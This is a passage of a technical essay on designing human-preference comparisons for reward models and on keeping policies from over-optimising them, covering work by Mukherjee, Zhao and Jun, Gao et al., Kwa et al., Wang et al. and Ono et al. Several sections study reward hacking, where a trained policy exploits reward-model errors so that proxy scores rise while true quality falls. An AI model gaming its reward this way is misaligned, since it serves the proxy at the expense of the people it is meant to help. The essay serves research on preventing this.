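This is the ordinary gain with αn measurements instead of n. With the independent priors used above, the end-point design maximises it for every α, so tempering addresses overconfidence but doesn't add measurements in the middle. This is because nature can distort only the parameters and the data that the design would produce. At the two ends, the curve 0.5x² and a flat line at 0.5 produce the same data, so the gain doesn't reflect how they differ between the ends.

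### Where the radius comes from

Huber's η, DuMouchel and Jones's τ and the radius ρ all represent how wrong the model might be, and the experimenter has to supply that number. Abdulsamad and colleagues say that how to calibrate α as data accumulate is an open problem. They needed a simulation, in which they knew the truth, to see that 0.147 worked well.

A fixed radius also allows for smaller departures from the model as the experiment grows. With 200 evenly spread measurements, covering the gap between 0.5x² and its best straight line takes a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 2.2 nats. With 20,000, it takes about 222 nats, although the true curve hasn't changed.

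If a design never tests an assumption, its data cannot show whether the assumption is true. Measurements at the ends are equally consistent with a coefficient of 0, 0.5 or 50 for x², so they provide no basis for choosing among them. Moving 20 of the 200 measurements to the middle makes it possible to estimate the coefficient, and raises the largest standard error of the line by less than 3%. A coefficient of 0.5 would then typically show up at about two standard errors. This design would still miss a bump halfway between the middle and one end.

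## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

A developer who pays for preference data has to decide where to take a limited number of measurements, a problem Smith studied in 1918. Each measurement is a comparison, and how much the developer learns from it depends on which two responses people see.

### The information in one comparison

Let z be the features of response A minus those of response B, and let y be 1 if a person chooses A and 0 if they choose B. Under the Bradley-Terry model with linear reward, the chance p of choosing A is the logistic function of θ · z, and the log-probability of the answer is

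y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to θ is (y − p) z. The Fisher information is the average of this derivative times its own transpose. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p),

information in one comparison = p(1 − p) z zᵀ

If the two rewards differ by 5, 99.3% of people choose the same response, and the comparison gives about 1/38 as much information as one between responses with equal rewards. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) makes the same point with chess, where we learn little about either player from a game between a world champion and a beginner. The paper concludes that good comparisons combine a large difference in features with a moderate difference in reward.

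These two aims conflict, because a larger difference in features usually brings a larger difference in reward. Take the earlier example where each extra hundred words lowers the reward by 0.5, and suppose people compare two correct answers of different lengths:

| Difference in length | Difference in reward | Share choosing the shorter answer | Information about the weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
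| 100 words | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 200 words | 1 | 73% | 0.79 |
| 480 words | 2.4 | 92% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 words | 5 | 99.3% | 0.66 |

The best comparison here is quite lopsided, with 92% of people preferring the same response. The ideal difference in length also depends on the weight the developer wants to learn. If the true weight were twice as large, the ideal difference would be 240 words.

### A design theorem for lists of answers

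Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, start from a set of questions that each come with K candidate answers. The developer chooses which questions to send to people, who either rate all K answers or rank them. For question i, a matrix Aᵢ holds the relevant feature vectors as columns. With ratings there is one column per answer, and with rankings there is one column per pair of answers, containing the difference in their features. A design π gives each question a share of the budget and has the information matrix

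V(π) = Σ π(i) Aᵢ Aᵢᵀ

The trace of Aᵢᵀ V(π)⁻¹ Aᵢ is the sum of the scaled prediction variances for question i. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a design minimises the largest of these sums exactly when it maximises det V(π), and that this minimum is d, the number of features. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem is the special case in which every Aᵢ has a single column.

Their algorithm, Dope, first finds the best design, which took 5 seconds for 100 questions and 50 seconds for 800. It then draws questions at random with the design's probabilities, fits θ by maximum likelihood and sorts the answers to every question by estimated reward. With rankings, the true information matrix depends on the unknown θ through factors like p(1 − p). Mukherjee and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which keeps these factors above some constant, and compute the design as if the factors equalled that constant.

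With ratings, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest sum of squared prediction errors for any question is at most of order

(d² + d log(1/δ)) / n

after n questions. One factor of d comes from the design theorem, since the worst scaled variance is d. The other comes from requiring the guarantee to hold in all d directions of θ at once.

Asking questions uniformly at random can do much worse than the optimal design. In an example from the paper, every question has two answers, and one feature appears in only one answer to one question. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and a budget of 10,000 ratings with noise variance 1. Uniform sampling gives the unusual question about ten ratings, so the typical error in that feature's weight is 0.32. The optimal design gives it 5,000 ratings, which reduces the error to 0.014. The other 999 questions share one informative feature,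 and the error in its weight rises only from 0.010 to 0.014.

That trade looks excellent if the unusual question matters as much as any other. But the design allocates half the budget to it even if users almost never ask anything similar, because the criterion depends only on the worst question, regardless of how common it is. The design also needs 5,000 independent answers to the same question, so the developer should ask many people.

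### Is it worth estimating the rewards first?

Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with several alternatives on two public datasets. They fitted a linear model to the recorded preferences and used it to simulate new ones, so the simulated preferences were guaranteed to satisfy the model's assumptions. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, with five answers each and 100 features, Dope needed 150 rankings to match the next-best method's results with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with two answers each and 36 features, Dope needed 300 comparisons to match that method's results with 1,000.

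They also tested whether ignoring θ in the design was a mistake by comparing it with a design that asks some questions with Dope, estimates θ from the answers and plans the rest of the study around that estimate. The table gives results for 500 simulated comparisons with 36 features.

| Design | Largest squared error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores θ throughout | 15.8 | 10.7% |
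| Uses an estimate of θ after 400 comparisons | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| Uses an estimate of θ after 100 comparisons | 100.4 | 14.2% |
| Uses the true θ | 9.2 | 9.2% |

An estimate of 36 weights from 100 yes-or-no answers is a poor basis for a design. The table also shows that two measures of success can differ widely. A squared error of 15.8 means the estimated reward difference for the worst pair is off by about 4, yet the same model orders 89% of pairs correctly.

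Shen and colleagues got better results from estimated rewards. They trained small neural networks as reward models and treated the last layer's inputs as the features φ. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, considered about 20,000 comparisons, selected between 125 and 1,000 of them and retrained the whole network on all the answers so far. They tested eight selection rules on responses from three language models and two datasets. The D-optimal rule, which uses both the feature differences and the estimated p(1 − p), gave the best and most stable results. It beat a rule that used only the feature differences, as Dope does, and a rule that picked the pairs whose estimated p was closest to 50%.

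The two findings are compatible. Shen and colleagues updated their estimate after every batch, and smaller batches worked better. They also judged performance by how well the models ranked responses, and on that measure Mukherjee and colleagues' redesigned studies did about as well as Dope when the switch came after 300 or 400 comparisons. A developer who can retrain often should probably use the estimates.

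However, Shen and colleagues used other reward models as annotators instead of people. This matters most for their finding that comparisons between responses to different prompts usually made learning more efficient. A reward model can easily score a poem against a tax calculation, but it is much less clear what a person would mean by preferring one to the other.

### Designs for direct preference optimisation

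The same designs apply to direct preference optimisation, because its policy implies a reward model. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the last layer of the language model as linear and computes a D-optimal design for it. Kveton, Li and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated log-odds of a preference is of order d/√n, up to logarithms. Its square matches the rate of Mukherjee and colleagues. Their method asks about each prompt at most once, so it cannot repeat the most informative questions as Dope does. To get the same rate, they have to assume that the prompts and responses are diverse enough. They also use the design to pick a subset of data that people have already labelled, which reduces computation but not the number of labels needed.

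*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of linear reward. It replaces each response's feature vector with the gradient of the response's implied reward, which measures how the reward would change if each weight in the language model changed slightly. The method then selects the pair whose difference in gradients is least like those of the pairs already chosen. Gradients for a whole language model are too large to store, so the method computes them for a small set of added weights and uses a random projection to compress them to, for example, 8,192 numbers. It also rescales every gradient to length one, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the method would otherwise favour short answers.

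Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO outperformed earlier methods across several models and datasets. Its guarantee covers fully connected networks that are wide enough. They argue that the conclusion extends to the transformers used in language models, but they don't prove this in the same form. They added random projection, rescaling and batch selection later, for practical reasons.

### Spending labels on undecided pairs

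Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to all designs that aim only for precise estimates. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's reward difference runs from 1 to 5, and another pair's from −0.2 to 0.3. A G-optimal design would ask about the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval is entirely above zero, so it is already clear which response people prefer. The preference in the second pair is still undecided because its interval contains zero. If the goal is to predict which response people prefer, the next question should be about the second pair.

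Their ideal design therefore minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of

standard error of the reward difference / size of the true reward difference

A developer doesn't know the true differences, so the method works in rounds. It estimates θ, drops the pairs that are already decided and designs the next round for the rest. Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

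half-width of the interval − size of the estimated difference

Zhao and Jun illustrate the savings with d pairs that each test a separate feature. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small ε. A G-optimal method spreads its labels over all pairs until it has decided the hardest one, which takes about d/ε² labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy rule takes about d + 1/ε², because it stops collecting labels for easy pairs. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal method needs about 410,000 labels and the greedy rule about 4,200.

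The example is as favourable as possible to their method, since only one pair is hard. If every difference were 0.1, both methods would need about 410,000 labels. It is also unclear whether every pair is worth deciding. When two responses differ by 0.01 in reward, people split 50.25% to 49.75%, so finding the better one takes an enormous number of labels, but a policy that chose the wrong one would lose only 0.01 in reward. In reply to a related point, Zhao and Jun say that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just find the best one. That is reasonable, but their criterion counts a mistake on a near-tie as just as bad as a mistake on a difference of 5.

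Their method also has a guarantee that depends on the true reward differences instead of the worst case. The guarantee's leading term is close to a lower bound that applies to every method with the same reliability. If no true difference exceeds 5, the leading term is at most about 19 times the lower bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The other terms are much larger. Before the first round, the method needs a rough estimate of θ, which it gets from a G-optimal design with a number of labels that grows like d². In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, with 15 features and 100 pairs, the formula requires more than 6 million of these warm-up labels at δ = 5%, but they used 75. With 4,096 features and 100,000 pairs, the formula requires over 600 billion. The guarantee's confidence intervals are also valid only if the choice of questions did not depend on the answers, so at the end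 the method repeats all the questions from the main rounds and fits the final model to the new answers.

The practical versions performed well. On Anthropic's data, with features from a frozen language model and people's recorded choices as labels, reward models trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly. Picking the pairs closest to 50% started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. The greedy rule beat every alternative, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

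### Learning one person's taste

A developer personalising a system can ask each user only a few questions. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) study this problem for image generation in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*. Their method builds four prompts in six steps, and at each step the user picks the best of four images. It builds the prompts so that the 24 images reveal as much as possible about the user's taste.

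The information again depends on the unknown θ. Schacht and colleagues reject the worst case and average over an uninformative prior, under which each image has a 25% chance of being the favourite. Mukherjee and colleagues replace the choice probabilities with a worst-case constant. Neither approach uses any information about what people like, so for two options both reduce to a constant times z zᵀ and would select the same comparisons under a criterion such as D-optimality.

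The average is also approximate. Schacht and colleagues average the choice probability p before calculating the information, which gives ¼ for two options. Averaging p(1 − p) itself gives a smaller number, about 0.15 if reward differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The approximation overestimates the information most for pairs with very different features.

In their test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user and chose images to match ten styles, such as watercolour or cyberpunk. The fitted model predicted about 60% of held-out choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and did about as well after 60 choices as after 300. Randomly built prompts led to worse predictions when there were fewer choices. These results used a strong penalty on large weights, which acts like a prior centred on zero. The penalty is a large part of why 60 choices can be enough, but it does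 not improve worst-case bounds.

### What the bound asks of a language model

The bounds for comparisons in linear models rest on four assumptions:

- The features are known and stay fixed while people answer.
- The reward is a linear function of those features.
- Answers are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to rankings.
- Rewards are bounded. Mukherjee and colleagues limit both θ and every feature vector to length 1.

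Retraining the network, as Shen and colleagues did after every batch, breaks the first assumption. But suppose that all four hold, and that there are 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B. A developer wants a squared error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the reward difference, or a 50% preference that looks like 52.5%. With the constant set to 1 and δ = 5%, the bound of Mukherjee and colleagues asks for

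(4,096² + 4,096 × 3) / 0.01 ≈ 1.7 billion comparisons

Anthropic's dataset has about 161,000 comparisons, for which the same formula gives a bound of 104 on the squared error. But if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a model that gives every response a reward of zero has a squared error of at most 4. The developer therefore learns nothing new from the bound until the dataset has about 4.2 million comparisons.

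Setting the constant to 1 makes the bound look tighter than the theorem justifies. For comparisons, the theorem multiplies the bound by an unspecified constant and by K⁶, which is 64 for pairs. For ratings, the proof gives explicit constants, so we can see where the large number comes from. The table assumes one rating per question, noise variance 1 and 4,096 features.

| Goal | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
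| Variance of 0.01 for the worst prediction, which no design can reach with fewer | 410,000 |
| Errors below 0.1 for all of 100,000 listed answers, with 95% probability | 12 million |
| Errors below 0.1 however many answers there are, with 95% probability | 27 billion |

Most of the comparisons are needed to cover answers that nobody has listed. If the developer only needs accurate predictions for 100,000 known answers, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 2,000. Mukherjee and colleagues mention this improvement, which replaces d² with d times a logarithm. But a policy trained on the reward model will write new answers, so developers usually want the stronger guarantee.

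Changing the loss helps too. Under the ranking bound for ratings, about 174,000 questions are enough to put two rated answers in the right order with 99% probability when their rewards differ by 1. That is not much larger than Anthropic's dataset. The corresponding bound for comparisons is again of order d². Even with its unspecified constant set to 1, it guarantees nothing about such a pair until there are about 270 million comparisons.

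Under its assumptions, the bound shows that 1.7 billion comparisons are enough for a good reward model, but not that this many are necessary. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matching lower bound. The floor from Kiefer's averaging argument was only about 1.6 million for the same error, roughly a thousandth of the bound, so the number needed could be far below 1.7 billion.

### Using a bound whose number is too large

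A bound can help a developer choose a design even if its numerical value is useless. In the example with 1,000 questions, the worst-case variance is about 330 times larger under uniform sampling than under the optimal design, and this ratio doesn't depend on any loose constant. Comparing the upper bounds of two methods may only show that one has a better proof, but in this example we can calculate both variances exactly, so the comparison is safe.

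According to the formula, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, but halving the number of features cuts the comparisons needed to about a quarter. With 100 features, as in the Nectar experiment, the requirement falls from 1.7 billion comparisons to about 1 million. However, a reward that is linear in 4,096 features may not be linear in 100, so cutting features can make the reward model worse even though the guarantee improves. More comparisons will not remove the resulting bias.

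A third use is to find pairs about which the data provide little information. These pairs have a large estimated variance zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is the information matrix of the data with p(1 − p) estimated from the fitted model. The developer can calculate this variance for any pair without relying on the bound's constants.

Zhao and Jun turn this variance into a check that a developer can compute. In their simulation with 15 features, a pair counts as "certified" if its estimated reward difference exceeds

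√(log(2N(2 + t)/δ)) × √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where N is the number of pairs and t the number of labels so far. H includes a small penalty term so that it always has an inverse. With 100 pairs, 10,000 labels and δ = 5%, the difference has to exceed about 4.2 standard errors. With 100,000 pairs and 10 million labels, it would have to exceed 5.6, however many features there are. The all-directions bound for ratings instead multiplies the standard error by about √(16d), or 256 for 4,096 features. Zhao and Jun's method certified more pairs than five alternatives at about 10,000 and 20,000 labels.

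This number is much more useful, but it is not yet a guarantee. The check resembles a theorem about confidence intervals that Zhao and Jun use elsewhere in the paper, but it omits the theorem's factor of 2.4. It also uses labels from questions that the method chose based on earlier answers, which the theorem does not allow. The theorem also applies only when every compared pair already has a small variance. Meeting that condition takes more than 120,000 labels for 15 features, six times as many as the simulation used, and at least 7.7 billion for 4,096 features.

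## From an accurate reward model to a good policy

A reward model can be accurate for almost every response in the data and still produce a bad policy, because training can make the rare responses it misjudges common. Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 1,000 is unusual and has a true reward of −3, but the reward model scores it at 2. Over responses from the original language model, the root-mean-square error is only 0.16. Training with τ = 0.2 multiplies the odds of an unusual response by exp(2/0.2), or about 22,000, so these responses make up 96% of the new policy's output. The average true reward falls from almost 0 to −2.9, and the reward model's root-mean-square error over the new policy's responses is 4.9.

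An accurate reward model can still lead to a bad policy because its data cover the original policy's responses well but the trained policy's responses poorly. Training moves the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates.

### Four responses and one unlucky vote

In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, the true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. (A third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero.) Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. The table shows the results for 10,000 comparisons if the person who compares B with C picks B.

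| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Margin for error | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

C is better than B by 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 27% chance that the person picks B anyway. If that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the class of truths allows, about 1.36, because that vote is the only evidence about it. A greedy policy, which always gives the top-scoring response, then gives A and has a regret of 1. More votes on A and B never correct this, so for large n the expected regret is about 0.27, above the proved minimum of 0.1.

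Meanwhile, the parameter error in the data-weighted norm shrinks as n grows. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the n comparisons depends on it, so it adds 2.36²/n to the squared error. With 10,000 comparisons, the total error after such a vote is typically about 0.03.

The problem is partly due to the design. A D-optimal design would split the votes equally between the two pairs, so the error in the first weight would shrink too. But a developer can't plan comparisons for responses that nobody has listed yet.

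### Pessimism and the coverage it needs

Zhu and colleagues repair the example by changing how the policy uses the data. Their method takes every list of weights within a distance f of the fitted one, in the data-weighted norm. It values each policy at the lowest reward that any of these weights would give it, and picks the policy with the highest such value. For linear rewards, this subtracts a margin from the fitted reward:

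margin = f × √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z)

Here z is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector, Σ is the average of the products of feature differences over the compared pairs, and λ is a small number that ensures the inverse exists. The table uses C as the reference and f = 5/√n, which is large enough to include the true weights about 98% of the time.

The margin for A and B stays at 5 no matter how many votes we collect, because only one vote concerns their first feature. The margin for D shrinks like 1/√n. With 10,000 comparisons, the pessimistic policy gives D, the best response. With fewer than about 2,500, the margin for D exceeds its fitted reward, so the policy usually gives C instead and has a regret of 0.1.

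The general theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ constant × f × √(z\*ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z\*)

where z\* is the value of z for the best policy. The coverage condition is that the last factor stays bounded as the data grow. Its square is the scaled variance from Kiefer's theory, evaluated at the best policy. In the example the factor is close to 1. The data need not cover bad policies at all, and if they don't cover the best one, the theorem still compares the pessimistic policy with any policy that they do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to constants, no method can have a better worst-case regret over all problems with the same coverage.

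The reference vector matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Subtracting it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a bad choice of vector can make the factor very large. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

A developer can't verify the condition directly, since it depends on the best policy, which is unknown. The guarantee also depends heavily on this condition. If the first true weight is 1 instead of −1, A is the best response, with a reward of 1.1. The greedy policy now goes wrong only if the person picks C over B, so its expected regret is again about 0.27. The pessimistic policy still never gives A, whichever way the vote goes, and has a regret of at least 1 at every sample size. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coverage factor for A is about √n, which cancels the benefit of more data.

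Across both cases, maximum likelihood has the smaller worst-case expected regret. A Bayesian whose prior for the first weight is symmetric about zero would also follow the single vote. Pessimism is better only if the good responses resemble the ones people have compared. That is a reasonable assumption for a language model that already imitates good answers, since most strange text is bad, but the votes don't establish it.

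Pessimism is also hard to apply to neural networks. For rewards that are not linear in the parameters, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that doesn't vanish as n grows, and they leave open the problem of removing it. They suggest that the usual KL penalty can substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to familiar responses.

### Reward curves that rise and then fall

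The classic evidence on over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons instead of people. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

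With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is 2.7 times larger, at 7.4 times the divergence. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

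The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect resembled that of early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits direct preference optimisation and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, and bounds the rule's regret.

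How far a policy can safely move should depend on how much data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study this with a simple model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the largest allowed KL divergence and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, then

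gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound depends on M because M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and the data give no reason to expect an unseen response to be better than average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best response in the data, and the maximum of m normal draws grows only like √(2 log m). The bound implies that the divergence budget should grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies raising it by only about 0.7 nats.

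Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxies, a curve in log M fitted about as well, and both fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%. They selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy. The budget in nats may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more divergence than selection does for the same gain.

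The model of Aouad and colleagues explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. Their proxy is the posterior mean of the reward, so a policy's true reward equals its proxy reward on average, and extra optimisation is useless but harmless. The gold score falls only if the proxy is worse than a posterior mean from the correct prior. A maximum likelihood fit can be worse, as in the example with four responses, and so can a posterior mean from a wrong prior.

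### Rare, enormous errors

Keeping a policy close to the original model does not always limit the damage from reward model errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, while its true quality stays at the original model's level.

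For example, suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a million. A policy that raises this to 1% gains more than 10 in average proxy reward at a divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains more than 10, at a divergence of only 0.00015 nats, and practically all of its responses are the same as before. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 from it would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

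If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This reassuring result can't describe the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where the gold score fell. The doubtful assumption is independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, its error depends on length, which also affects quality.

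The existence of a harmful policy also doesn't mean that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards rule out the extreme failure. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked roughly normal on text from a language model. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

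### Training against a set of possible rewards

A developer who doubts the fitted rewards can train a policy against a set of alternatives, called an ambiguity set. The mirror-image example suggests that the policy should minimise its largest regret, the standard Savage preferred, rather than maximise its lowest reward. If the first weight could be −1 or 1, a policy that maximises its lowest reward never gives A. A policy that minimises its largest regret gives A and D half the time each, and its regret is 0.5 whichever weight is correct.

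Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to language models. For each prompt, their ambiguity set contains every list of rewards whose absolute differences from the fitted rewards r̂ add up to at most δ, the radius. (They start from probability distributions over rewards, but only the average reward of each response affects the result.) If a policy gives response i with probability πᵢ, then

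worst-case value = Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ max πᵢ

worst-case regret = δ + max(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ

In the first formula, an imagined opponent uses the whole budget δ to lower the reward of the policy's most likely response. In the second, the opponent raises the reward of a high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. The table shows the best policies when three responses have fitted rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

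| Radius δ | Probabilities that maximise worst-case value | Probabilities that minimise worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 58%, 33%, 8% |
| 20 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 36%, 33%, 31% |

With δ = 1, the regret-based policy has a regret of at most 0.375 for any truth in the set, compared with 0.5 for always giving the top response and 0.75 for the value-based policy. The value-based policy treats the responses it uses as equals, which ignores their ranking.

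A large radius still drives the regret-based policy towards uniform choice. Once δ is much larger than the differences between fitted rewards, the opponent can make any response the best one by a wide margin, and will pick the response with the smallest probability. The regret is then about δ(1 − min πᵢ), which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. In this example, for any δ above 1.5, the solution is

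πᵢ = 1/3 + (r̂ᵢ − average of r̂)/δ

and the second term disappears as δ grows. Choosing uniformly among three decent answers may be fine, but choosing uniformly among all possible texts would produce gibberish.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the fitted rewards rank every response correctly, the regret-based policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-based one. This supports the regret-based policy less than it seems to, because always giving the top response has no regret when the ranking is correct. The theorem therefore only shows that the less cautious of the two policies does at least as well when caution is unnecessary.

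### Choosing the radius, and the 2026 comparison

To set the radius, Wang and colleagues generate responses to a small set of prompts with the original policy. They score these with both the proxy and a stronger gold model, and the total absolute difference per prompt gives a starting value. During training they increase the radius in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the original. Their justification is an inequality that holds for every λ > 0:

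average error under the new policy ≤ (1/λ) × [KL + log(average of exp(λ × error) under the original policy)]

The last term is unknown, so they treat it as a constant and tune the rate of increase on held-out prompts scored by the gold model. If the error is heavy-tailed, that term is infinite for every λ and the inequality guarantees nothing. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues.

The training algorithm only approximates the exact solution. It works with small groups of sampled responses and adds a bonus to the proxy score. The bonus is meant to be largest for responses that score well but are unlikely under the current policy. Because the algorithm is approximate, the regret cap in the three-response example may not hold for the trained network.

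The experiment compared the method with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The policy was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The gold reward came from a separate reward model, not from people. The table gives improvements over the original policy, averaged over five runs.

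| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Protecting the worst-case value did worse than no protection, as Savage's ladder would suggest. The evidence for guarding against worst-case regret is more mixed, because the simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, did worse than both standard algorithms. The gain therefore came partly from spreading the bonus and letting the radius grow.

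The peak is also a generous measure, because finding it requires the gold model. Wang and colleagues used that model to calibrate the radius, tune the settings and identify the best moment in each run, though never to update the policy. A developer who has only people's votes can't do these things as easily, since votes don't show the absolute error in a score. Even the winning policy's proxy reward improved by 1.10 more than its gold reward.

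### What a sign certificate covers

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, certify the sign of a response's advantage, which is a much narrower guarantee than one on regret. They calculate how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign. In GRPO and similar algorithms, the advantage is the response's score minus the average score of its group. Training raises the response's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

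Let h be the response's feature vector in the reward model's last layer and h̄ the average over the group. The certified radius is

Δ = |advantage| / length of (h − h̄)

The certificate guarantees that the sign of this one response's advantage stays the same under any change of Euclidean length less than Δ to the final linear layer's weights, provided the features and the group of responses are held fixed.

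A certified sign can still be wrong, because the method doesn't show that the true weights lie within Δ of the fitted ones. In the first example, where the features are correctness and length, suppose response A has features (1, 3), B has (0, 1), and the fitted weights are (2, −0.5). In a group of just these two, A has an advantage of 0.5 and a radius of 0.45, which is the distance to the nearest weights that make A and B tie, (1.8, −0.9). If people dislike length more than the model assumes, and the true weights are (2, −1.5), then B is better and the certified sign is wrong. The certificate remains valid because it only covers weights less than 0.45 from the fitted ones, and the true weights are 1 away.

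The radius is also the same in every direction of the weights, whereas Zhu and colleagues' margin is wide only in directions that the data covered poorly. Ono and colleagues accept this so that developers can use reward models without having their training data. Like the A and E criteria for designs, the radius depends on the units of the features.

During training, the method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which gives the advantage's worst-case value over changes of length up to ε. It sets ε so that a chosen fraction of the responses in each batch has a radius Δ smaller than ε. The factor is negative for these responses, so their advantages change sign and training pushes the policy in the opposite direction from the one the reward model's scores imply. In one test the fraction is 0.4, so this happens to 40% of responses however accurate the reward model is. ε is therefore a tuning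 parameter and not an estimate of the reward model's error.

The method often worked well anyway. Ono and colleagues measured how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rate was 60% for the new method and 21% for a standard variant of GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new method reached 66%, about the same as the standard variant, while another method reached 78%. When they made the KL penalty very small, the gold reward collapsed with or without the new method.

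They also tested changes that the certificate doesn't cover by perturbing all of the reward model's parameters. The scores of responses with a larger radius kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. These responses also agreed more often with the gold model. The results are useful evidence that a small radius indicates an unreliable score, but they come from measurements on particular models, not from a proof.

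### Several kinds of pessimism in one formula

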